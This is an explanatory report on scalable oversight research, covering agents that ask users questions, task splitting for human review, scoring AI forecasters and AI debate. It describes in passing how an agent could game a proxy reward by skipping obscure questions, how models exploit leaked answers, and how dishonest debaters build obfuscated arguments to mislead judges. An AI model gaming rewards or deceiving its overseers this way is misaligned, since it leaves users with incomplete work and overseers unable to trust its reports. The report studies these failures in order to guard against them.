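In a separate test on the first two parts of the document, limiting the questions to simple choices improved the score for core functions by 4.7%. A version that also carried the answers through the tree improved it by 11.7%, even with a smaller model updating the tree. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping track of the user's answers. Zhou and colleagues warn, however, that an early misunderstanding could spread through the later questions in the same way.

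Better documents also led to better websites. Claude Opus 4.5 built sites from the documents. An AI judge found that the sites based on the tree met 66% of the requirements, compared with 34% for sites based on documents written without questions.

The evidence from real users is limited. One hired non-expert worked through ten cases, and the documents improved as that person answered more questions. Zhou and colleagues did not report how the same person would have done in an ordinary conversation. A simulated user has a complete set of wishes from the start, but a real customer may not know how sensitive an alert should be until alerts start arriving.

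### Training on the user's answers

The user's replies arrive within minutes, long before anyone could judge a finished website. Zhou and colleagues therefore tried using them to train the agent that asks the questions. In the simplest version, the reward for a conversation was

reward = − (number of "don't care" answers) / (number of answers)

An agent trained this way should learn to ask about what matters to users. Training again used simulated users and covered only the overview and the core functions.

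| Training of the question-asking agent | Same models as in training | With GPT-5 instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 53.2% | 61.6% |
| User's answers only | 53.6% | 62.9% |
| User's answers and expert scores | 55.9% | 65.9% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that feedback from non-experts is enough to improve the agent, but these gains are very small. Their paper gives the first starting score as 52.7% in one place and 53.2% in another, a difference larger than the 0.4-point gain in the table. With the same models as in training, scores rose on the two parts of the document that training had covered, but the average for the other three fell from 50.0% to 48.7%. With GPT-5, that average rose slightly.

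Adding expert scores worked better. The scores came from comparing the agent's work with the hidden document, which no developer would have for a real customer. Training also reduced the number of questions, which saves users time.

The simple reward is also a proxy that an agent could exploit. It could avoid "don't care" answers by asking only about popular features and skipping obscure matters, such as how long to keep customers' data. The user would find every question relevant and wouldn't learn what the questions had left out.

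### Splitting to do the work and splitting to judge it

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, like many research agents, splits its work to get it done. It divides everyday requests, such as researching a topic and updating a set of slides, into up to six subtasks. Each subtask passes its answer and any files to the next, without the detailed record of how the agent produced them. This keeps the model from filling its context window or losing track of its goal, but a human reviewer might need that record.

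When all the subtasks are done, a model checks the result against the original request and fills in what is missing. Zheng and colleagues added this step because completing every subtask does not guarantee that the result meets the whole request. They tested splitting and checking separately on 104 tasks, and an AI judge scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Version | Score | Average time per task |
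|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.771 | 27.6 minutes |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38.1 minutes |
| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 minutes |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 minutes |

The final check helped as much as splitting did and added about two minutes, whereas splitting added about ten. Differences of two or three points on 104 tasks could partly be chance, and the simplest version beat the full system on 12 of the tasks. In one task, the agent had to revise slides about the language of flowers. It gathered the text and pictures but failed at the subtask of editing the slides. The final check found that the file was missing, and the repair step produced it.

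No person judged any of these subtasks, and the experiment didn't measure whether a person could have done so more easily. A split that helps the agent may not help the reviewer, or vice versa. In the AssistV experiments, telling GPT-4 to write its programs in separate functions from the start reduced the average share of test cases passed from 41.5% to 37.4%. Results were better when GPT-4 wrote the program in its own way and the program was split afterwards for the person who had to repair it.

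A developer can therefore split a task one way for doing the work and another way for reviewing it. The first split should be judged by the quality of the finished product, and the second by how quickly and accurately people find the product's faults, which is close to what AssistV measures.

### Reviewing a long run after it ends

Splitting a task for review is harder when an agent has worked alone for hours, because the reviewer has to understand its decisions as well as its output. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who leaves an agent to study a question overnight. By morning it has processed more than 120 papers, run 46 experiments and written 166 reports. It has also narrowed six families of models to two and adopted a scoring rule that throws out partly correct answers. Either choice could change the conclusion, but the researcher would have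 to find both in a very long log.

Such choices had already caused problems for some of the 12 researchers and engineers Suh and colleagues interviewed. One had discovered by accident that an agent had set a sample size of 20 instead of 2,000. Another said a single incorrect "if" statement had invalidated an entire experiment, an error an expert caught only because the result looked suspicious.

Atlas arranges the run as a tree, with the research goal at the root and a node for each turn the agent took. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, with the reasons it recorded. The reviewer can trace a finding back to the decision that led to it, or view the papers, experiments and findings in a table, a timeline or several other displays. Unlike the tree of website choices, this tree appears after the agent has made its decisions, so the reviewer can use it to decide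 which results to trust and what to redo, but not to prevent a bad decision.

Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on topics of their own, one with Atlas and one with an ordinary chat window and document viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items each. The researchers had 20 minutes for each review.

The median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Thirteen of the 14 participants also reported a lower workload with Atlas. The ordinary log contained the same rejected and postponed directions, but participants often failed to notice them. Reviewers can therefore miss important choices even in a complete record if those choices don't stand out.

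Six participants kept using Atlas for about a week. One of them had the impression from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent never got the intended data.

These results come from research projects, though Suh and colleagues expect similar problems when agents build websites. The results also rest on what participants reported, and the study did not test whether people using Atlas found more of the agent's mistakes. Such reports need some caution, because programmers' guesses about which split would help them were worthless in the AssistV study. But those programmers guessed before doing any repairs, while Atlas's users had reviewed a run with each system before comparing the systems.

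## Forecasts that take months or years to resolve

A reviewer can check a program by running it, but nobody can check today whether a new tram line will carry 50,000 passengers a day in 2036. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, include in their definition of the task that the forecaster must commit to probabilities before anyone can observe the result. Hiring more reviewers or giving them smaller pieces might improve the forecast, but they would still have to wait for the 2036 passenger figures to check it, which would then take minutes.

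### How to score a forecast

A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens, so forecasters need a score that takes the probability into account. A common one is the Brier score:

(p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

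Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, which is the lowest, by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by claiming to be certain. But one result is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill. Even if 70% is the right probability, the forecast will score worse than a guess of 50% three times in ten, so judging a forecaster requires many resolved questions.

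An average score can also hide the skill that matters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compares two forecasters on 50 questions that are close to coin tosses and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. The first predicts the rare events perfectly but can only guess at the coin tosses, and averages 0.125, where lower is better. The second does somewhat better than chance on the coin tosses but cannot predict the rare events, and averages about 0.10. A developer who chose by average score would pick the second forecaster, even though only the first can predict rare events such as disasters.

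### Level with people over a few months

On questions that resolve soon, AI models are now about as good as very good human forecasters. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' scores against the professionals, where zero would mean that the two teams did equally well:

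| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better, although four of them individually outscored every bot. Other results are similar. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI models had probably tied with superforecasters, people with outstanding records on short-range questions. The Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, has only about fifty questions a season, so luck has a large effect on who wins. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people took the top two places in spring 2026 and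 a bot came third. AI systems took the top two places in September, as the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

The contests include questions such as who will win the coming elections in Nepal. Metaculus's summer comparison ran from May to August, so its results are not evidence about forecasts for 2036.

Short-range accuracy may be a poor guide to which forecasting method will do best at long range. *Long-Horizon Forecasting of Complete Financial Statements with Forma* (2026) compares methods of predicting company accounts from one quarter to five years ahead, measured by the share of the variation in results that each explains (R²). One quarter ahead, a random forest, which is a standard statistical method, scored 39.8%, and Forma, a model built for the task, scored 39.0%. Five years ahead, Forma scored 22.5% and the random forest 19.3%.

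The accuracy of general-purpose language models fell even more than Forma's as they forecast further ahead. On a sample of companies used to test them, the best of these models explained 32.5% of the variation one quarter ahead and 7.8% five years ahead, while Forma explained 38.0% and 23.7%.

A likely reason is that next quarter's accounts usually resemble this quarter's, whereas accounts in five years depend on slow changes that hardly show yet, such as a rival's new factory. Rewarding a model only for quick results does little to teach it about slow changes. The comparison doesn't test this explanation directly, because it measured how well models forecast, not what they had learned from different training questions. But its results fit Ought's worry that AI would lag on long-range tasks because it had too few outcomes to train on.

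### Building a distant forecast from nearer events

One way to get an earlier signal is to find nearer events that would change the distant probability. Let U be the event that the tram line carries 50,000 passengers a day in 2036, and let C be the event that the city starts charging drivers to enter the centre by 2028. A forecaster puts the chance of the charge at 40%. The tram has a 60% chance of reaching its target with the charge and a 10% chance without it. Then

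P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)
     = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30

In 2028 the forecaster will get a score for the 40%, and the forecast for 2036 will move to either 60% or 10%.

Suppose one link is wrong. Most drivers would respond to the charge by taking the bus or working at home, so the tram's true chance with the charge is 20%. The original forecast should have been 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14, so it was 16 points too high. If the city does introduce the charge, the forecast rises to 60% when it should be 20%, and the error grows to 40 points. The forecaster's expected Brier score for 2036 is then 0.32, worse than guessing 50%. The 2028 outcome tested the forecast of the charge but not the link between the charge and the tram, so a forecaster can do well on the nearer event and end up further from the truth about the distant one.

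The Forecasting Research Institute tried this kind of splitting on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe hour-long interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts, most of whom thought the risk was high. Interviewers asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a given year, typically 2030, 2050 or 2070, and that would greatly change the person's estimate of the risk. The team turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to resolve. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. They estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

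From these estimates, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how much of the uncertainty about extinction each answer would remove on average. In the notation of the tram example, the measure is

share removed = 1 − [ P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C)) ] / H(P(U))

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). H measures uncertainty. It is largest when p is one half and zero when the answer is certain. By this measure, learning whether the city will charge drivers removes 24% of the uncertainty about the tram.

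The extinction questions removed much less. The highest-rated one, at 6.3%, was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world would then fail to reduce the risk of a repeat. The best question for 2030, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would be shutting many people out of things like their bank accounts, elections or the internet. On average, the new questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

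That 3.6% comes mostly from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The average for the other seven was about 0.5%. The interviews produced better questions than those on the websites, but even the better ones would leave nearly all the uncertainty in place. A separate group of experts, who were more worried about AI, expected to learn even less from events by 2030. They expected questions about those events to remove 0.6% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 5.9% for questions about 2050 to 2070.

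The links are also hard to estimate. Forecasters' first answers in the survey were often inconsistent. For example, someone might put the risk of extinction at 1%, but give an event a 50% chance of happening and extinction a 4% chance if that event happened. Those last two numbers imply a risk of at least 2%. Forecasters were asked to revise such answers, but the inconsistency alone did not show which number to change.

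The two groups sometimes disagreed about whether an outcome should raise or lower their estimates of the risk. One question was whether any AI system would be both highly capable and apparently aligned with human aims by 2070. If there were none, the experts would on average raise their estimate by about half and the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth, perhaps because the superforecasters thought such a world would probably have no highly capable AI at all. Learning the answer won't show which group was right about what it implies for the risk.

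The first shortlisted questions are due to resolve in 2030. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking the forecasters then whether their estimates have changed as they predicted. Even if they have, their conditional forecasts could still be wrong. Most research on human forecasting covers periods of up to two years, and there is little evidence on how accurate people's conditional forecasts are. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast the extinction question, four of the nearer events and the links between them. It closes on 1 July 2100.

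### Scoring contradictions at once

If a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one number is wrong, and nobody has to wait for the vote to know it. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, developed this into a test. A language model takes a question and writes others that are logically related to it. The forecaster answers each one separately, and a program checks the answers against ten rules of probability, including

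P(A) + P(not A) = 1
P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B)

The penalty for breaking a rule is the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the answers. If the forecaster gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the penalty is

−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

The penalty is zero when p and q add up to 1. Answers of 50% and 60% miss that total by ten points and get a penalty of 0.010. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss it by ten points, but their penalty is 0.057, because an error matters more when the forecaster claims to be nearly certain.

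Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency predicts accuracy, using questions that resolved between May and August 2024, drawn from forecasting websites and news articles. They tested eight language models, some with different prompts, and compared their penalties with their later Brier scores. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that penalties and Brier scores rose exactly in step, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

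| Measured before the results were known | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the conditional rule, P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Breaking the rule for an event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Breaking the rule for "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Breaking any of the ten rules, combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Mistakes on a university-level exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

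Stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, and the combined penalty predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam in the last row, which had nothing to do with forecasting. A second measure of inconsistency did better, with combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The correlation of 0.92 is high, but it is the highest among ten rules, and the set of forecasters was small. The rule's good results on both sets of questions are still encouraging, because it tests the same kind of multiplication used to build the tram forecast.

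Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to remove contradictions. The adjusted answers broke the targeted rules less often but did not reliably follow other rules better or become more accurate. Training a model to minimize the penalty for inconsistency would therefore be risky. For example, a model that answers 50% to everything passes the check on opposites perfectly, though it fails the conditional rule.

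A forecaster can also pass every check and still be wrong. Here are two sets of answers about the tram:

| Question | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Will the city charge drivers by 2028? | 40% | 40% |
| If it does, will the tram reach its target? | 60% | 20% |
| If it doesn't, will the tram reach its target? | 10% | 10% |
| Will both the charge and the target happen? | 24% | 8% |
| Will the tram reach its target? | 30% | 14% |
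| Will the tram miss its target? | 70% | 86% |

Neither forecaster contradicts itself, so both get a penalty of zero. If B is right about how drivers will respond to the charge, A's forecast is more than double what it should be, and no logical check will reveal the error. The checks would catch a third forecaster who agreed with A on the first three questions but gave the tram a 50% chance overall.

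Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Developers can use these checks now to compare models on longer forecasts. But the correlations in the table come from questions that resolved within months, and nobody yet knows whether they hold for questions that take several years.

### Training on questions about the past

A model doesn't know what happened after its training text ends. Developers can ask it to forecast a later event whose outcome is already known, keep the answer hidden and score the forecast immediately. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) chose this method in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* because waiting for events was "too slow as a feedback loop". They had one language model write questions from about 248,000 news articles and another filter them, which left 52,183 questions. A later question, written the same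 way, asked who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.

For each question, the model being trained gave an answer and its confidence in that answer, q. Its reward was

1 + [1 − (1 − q)²]  if the answer was right
−q²  if it was wrong

The terms with q are an adapted Brier score. When Chandak and colleagues used that score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. A correct guess made with 10% confidence earned only 0.19, so the model gained little by guessing at hard questions. Adding a point for a correct answer cut these "Unknown" responses to about 4%.

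The trained model, with 8 billion parameters, got a better Brier score than a 120-billion-parameter model on 302 questions from May to August 2025. Its forecasts also contradicted each other less on questions reaching to 2028, with a 44% improvement on the betting measure. Training on real outcomes therefore improved consistency, although removing contradictions had not improved accuracy. It is not yet known whether the forecasts for 2028 are more accurate.

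The main danger is that a question's text may give away the answer. More than 40% of the questions selected for training contained their own answer, although the model that wrote them had been instructed to avoid this. A model trained on questions from which these answers had not been removed became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the text instead of working it out.

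Other leaks are harder to find. In their work on pitfalls, Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows the answer is being scored in 2025 can infer that it must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Search engines can also leak information. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returns pages about American politics, because the search engine's results are influenced by what happened on that date in 2021. The date when a model's knowledge ends is also unreliable. GPT-4o normally showed no knowledge of events after October 2023, but when told that its knowledge ran to November, it described a meeting held that month.

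Researchers have tried to measure and prevent leaks. *TEMPO* (2026) describes a way to train models not to use knowledge from after a chosen date. It measures leaks by counting the share of a model's claims that cite later information, which could miss a model that uses such information in its probabilities without citing it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports a search of 1,024 summaries given to its models, eight of which contained the correct answer or a figure close to it. The study used the current price on a prediction market as the correct answer. That price is available immediately, even for a question that resolves years later, but a model trained on it learns to agree with the traders whether or not they are right.

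Training can leak answers from one question to the next. A model that has just learned who won an election can easily infer who won the winning party's primary. Developers can avoid this by training on the questions in date order, as researchers did with 10,000 questions for *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). But by the time the model reaches a question about December, it has already learned what happened in November. Paleka and colleagues point out that this teaches it to forecast only a short way ahead.

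Many questions from the same period may also depend on one event. Suppose 100 questions about 2025 all depend on who wins the 2024 American election, and each candidate has a 50% chance. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and averages 0.25. A gambler who treats one candidate as certain to win averages either 0 or 1. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, twice as bad, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time. A developer with results from only one such period could easily choose the gambler. Testing forecasters on several separate periods would help, but few are available when each forecast spans years.

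Even with better filtering, a model can practise only on events between the end of its knowledge and today. A model whose knowledge ends in early 2025 has less than two years of events by the end of 2026, and each new model with more recent knowledge starts with less. The forecasts may be shorter still, because Chandak and colleagues supplied news from up to a month before each event. To practise ten-year forecasts with known answers, a model would have to know nothing that happened after 2016.

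## Debate: checking one branch of an argument

An argument with many parts can take a long time to judge, even when every fact in it is available today. Debate lets people leave most of those parts unchecked. One AI gives an answer and a second disputes it. Each exchange narrows the dispute to a smaller claim, until the claim is simple enough for a person to settle. The AI that is right about that last claim wins, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018.

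Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software, in which one AI writes a large pull request and another reviews it:

1. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function on that input and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a software library.
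4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documented one.

A person can now look up the version and decide who wins, without having read the pull request.

Debate is closely related to iterated amplification. Beth Barnes, who ran early trials of debate, compared the two in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), using the example of choosing a holiday destination. In debate, the person watches two models each propose a destination and criticise the other's proposal, whereas in amplification the person hands subtasks to a model.

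### One leaf in ten thousand

Suppose an argument rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for four levels. The bottom level has 10⁴ = 10,000 claims, and checking them all at five minutes each would take 833 hours. A debate follows one path from the top to the bottom, so the judge checks only one of these claims, which takes five minutes. A fifth level would raise the number of bottom-level claims to 100,000 but add only one step to the debate.

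Ought's experts had taken a similar shortcut when they agreed on a single path through a tree and conceded the rest. The judge can safely skip 9,999 leaves only if the opponent would have led the judge to a false leaf had there been one. For that, a false conclusion must rest on a false claim or faulty step somewhere in the tree, the opponent must be able to find the fault, and the judge must recognise it when the debate reaches it.

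When these conditions hold, debate can also catch omissions, such as the depot's expiring lease in the bus report. An opponent that knows about the lease can dispute the step from "the costs, range and power are acceptable" to "the city should buy the buses", and the judge then only has to read the lease.

Debate does not shorten the wait for future events, though. Two AIs can argue only about whether today's evidence supports a forecast.

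### How people cheated

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe trials at OpenAI in which people played both debaters and the judge. The debaters argued about physics problems whose answers the judge did not know. The researchers repeatedly changed the rules because dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win.

| What a dishonest debater could do | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Answer vaguely and steer away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims, and the next round is about one of them |
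| Make true claims that together suggest something false | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Decide later what an ambiguous statement meant | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know how the debate continued |
| Return to the same question for ever | Choosing the topic of the next round costs part of the debater's score |

Uncertain claims needed a different scoring method. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever gave the true outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead scored each debater by the logarithm of the probability they gave the true outcome. Compared with the honest debater, the dishonest one then gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, when the claim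 is true and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, when it is false. On average, the dishonest debater scores about 0.09 lower.

### Errors that neither side can find

The researchers could not fix the next problem, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could build a long argument containing a fatal error without knowing where the error was. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong but could not find the error either.

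A small example is the question of whether 91 is a prime number. If it were, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, because 2 raised to the power p − 1 leaves 1 for every odd prime p. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, though this calculation does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater who says that 91 is prime can make two claims:

- No number from 2 to 5 divides 91.
- No number from 6 to 9 divides 91.

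The honest debater knows that one of them is false, but not which one. With 91, a few divisions are enough to find the factor 7. Barnes and Christiano's version uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that no published method can factor in a reasonable time. The debaters can keep halving the range, but the honest one can only guess which half to dispute.

If only one leaf in the tree with 10,000 leaves is false, an opponent who guesses at every level reaches it in about one debate in 10,000, and the dishonest debater wins the rest.

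Telling the judge to distrust any argument that one side calls flawed would not help. An honest argument can be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can say of it, "There must be a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it." The judge would then reject true arguments, but would accept false ones if told instead to trust every argument until someone shows the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano do not think prime numbers would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. As far as they could see, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. The debater picks a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and is about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues for it, and repeats. Before long, some of the claims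 are almost certainly false, but together they support whatever the debater wants.

Honest arguments about the same questions already had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out, enough for even rare misjudgements to add up. Judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single leaf to favour the honest side.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. If one false leaf in 10,000 is enough to ruin the conclusion, checking 100 leaves at random finds it 1% of the time. But if the conclusion fails only when at least a tenth of the leaves are false, 44 random checks will find a false one at least 99% of the time. They believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that a single false leaf can ruin. An expert is often justified in being 90% sure of something without being able to write out,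 in a reasonable time, reasons that a layperson could check step by step.

The same kind of hidden error can also mislead a team in iterated amplification that combines 10,000 answers, and the team has no opponent who might suspect it.

### Writing out the whole argument

The original proposal included a proof that an honest debater can win on extremely complex problems, but the proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Such a debater could factor RSA-2048 and immediately identify the false claim. Later theory covers debates in which both sides have limited computing power.

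*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) sets two requirements for debate. The honest AI should need little more computation than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgements should stay fixed however large the problem is. A person checking a contract, for example, would read the same small number of sentences whether it ran to ten pages or a thousand. The paper proves that both requirements can be met in several settings, including one in which the person's judgements are partly random.

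The method avoids obfuscation because the debaters write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. A debater who claims that RSA-2048 is prime would have to write out the details behind a statement like "there is no factor in this range" instead of leaving them for later. The opponent could then check the steps one by one and show the judge the first false one.

This takes the AI a lot of work. In the software example, the author would have to document how every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument that people can judge may be far longer than the reasoning the AI needs for itself. For example, if its length grew with the cube of the length of the AI's own reasoning, 1,000 steps would become a billion. This is why researchers originally wanted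 debates that explore a single path.

The more recent *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies proofs in which a single AI, with no opponent, convinces the judge, again with limited computation for both the AI and the judge and with access to human judgements.

### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues return to following one path, but they no longer ask the honest side to find the error. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and splits it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities. A round goes like this:

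1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how they depend on one another.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability looks wrong.
4. The next round is about that subclaim, and the prover says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.

In the last round, a person judges the claim that is left. The prover's reward for a round is

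direction × (result − p)

where p is the estimator's probability, and the direction is +1 if the prover called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the last round the result is the person's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds it is a result drawn from the estimator's own probabilities for the subclaims, so the prover earns points by exposing inconsistencies. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

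Suppose the prover says that a 617-digit number is prime and splits the claim into ten subclaims, one for each range of possible factors. The estimator knows that the number isn't prime, and can now say so without knowing the factors. It reports that exactly one subclaim is false and gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover doesn't know which one is false either, so the subclaim it picks is probably true. If it is, the estimator's 90% was too low by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that range into ten again, the estimator gives each part a 1% chance of being false, and the error shrinks to one percentage point, so the dishonest prover gains almost nothing.

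Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always find such probabilities, even for arguments much less tidy than this one. It tests estimates against copies of the prover and adjusts them until the prover can't tell them from the truth. This takes more computation than the prover uses, but a limited amount. The computation includes a factor of q × 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten, so the theorem is useful only for splits into a few parts.

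The price of this protection is that an estimator can also defeat a true argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. Honest provers therefore need what the paper calls a stable argument. If each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must change with a probability of at most

ρ × ε

where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is what most studies find. A sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be overturned to change the answer. The worst case is therefore ε = 1/4 with a certain change in the conclusion, so ρ is 4.

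An honest prover that knows the answer to every subclaim can win against any estimator if the argument has a stable split. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, whether or not the argument is stable. Unstable arguments are rejected, including true ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of the authors found and corrected the error.

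The value of ρ matters a great deal because an honest prover's average reward is guaranteed to be at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ in a tree with d levels. Suppose a tree has four levels and each claim splits into ten subclaims, all of them true. If a claim stands as long as more than half of its subclaims do, ρ is 2 and the guaranteed reward is 1/32. If every subclaim is essential, ρ is 10 and the guaranteed reward is 1/100,000. Training can use the reward only if the estimator's possible errors are smaller than it, and making those errors ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much computation.

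I think this solves half of the obfuscated arguments problem, because it keeps a dishonest AI from winning with an argument that nobody can check. It does not help an honest AI whose true conclusion depends on every one of 10,000 steps, and Barnes and Christiano thought that many important conclusions are like that. In the software example, the author can sometimes make a fragile argument stable by adding tests, so that the case for the code still holds if a few of them prove less than expected. The equivalent for a business plan or a new law is less clear. The prover must also know whether its own subclaims are true, and an expert who relies on intuition may not.

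### Results with human and AI judges

Most experiments have tested a simpler kind of debate, in which a judge reads a short exchange and chooses an answer. Often the debaters can read and quote from a story that the judge can't see. Results were poor at first. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading one or two rounds of arguments didn't help people answer hard questions about a text.

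Later trials went better. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues compared debates between people with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate for human and AI judges.

| Judges | Compared with | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | One adviser | 74% | 84% |
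| People, 2024 | No help | 60% | 88% |
| AI models, 2024 | No help | 48% | 76% |
| People, 2026 | Their own earlier answers | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The gains in 2024 look very large partly because judges without help had not seen the story and could do little more than guess. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) also tried tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge. AI judges still did better with debate than with a single adviser, but results were mixed when debate was compared with the judge answering alone. When a model is better at mathematics than its judge, the situation is closer to these tasks than to the hidden story.

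The last row of the table comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). The researchers recorded what judges believed beforehand to avoid crediting debate with answers the judges already knew. People improved by 16 percentage points but still got more than two in five answers wrong. AI judges weaker than the debaters did not correct themselves, which is a problem because developers would like to use AI judges for most training and have people judge only a sample. The researchers also report that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that rise is 1.0, so the test found no evidence of an effect.

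Judges who start with strong opinions are a harder test of debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people assessed factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. With debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the people. AI judges did worse than people in the 2026 study, so I would not draw a general conclusion about them from either study.

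The evidence is least encouraging when judges already have an answer from a good AI. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer scores 90%. To beat that, a method has to help judges reject wrong answers without making them doubt the right ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which judges knew that the AI was usually right. The methods tested gave no overall advantage, although seeing arguments for both answers helped when the AI was wrong.

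Two further studies look at what happens as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) gave both ratings like those of chess players. When the overseen system was 400 points ahead, enough for a chess player to score about 91%, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and at most 13.5% in three other games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that all these rates fall as the overseen system gets stronger. That paper tests debate for its intended purpose of producing rewards for training. It finds that showing weak judges a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument against the answer helps them reward stronger models.

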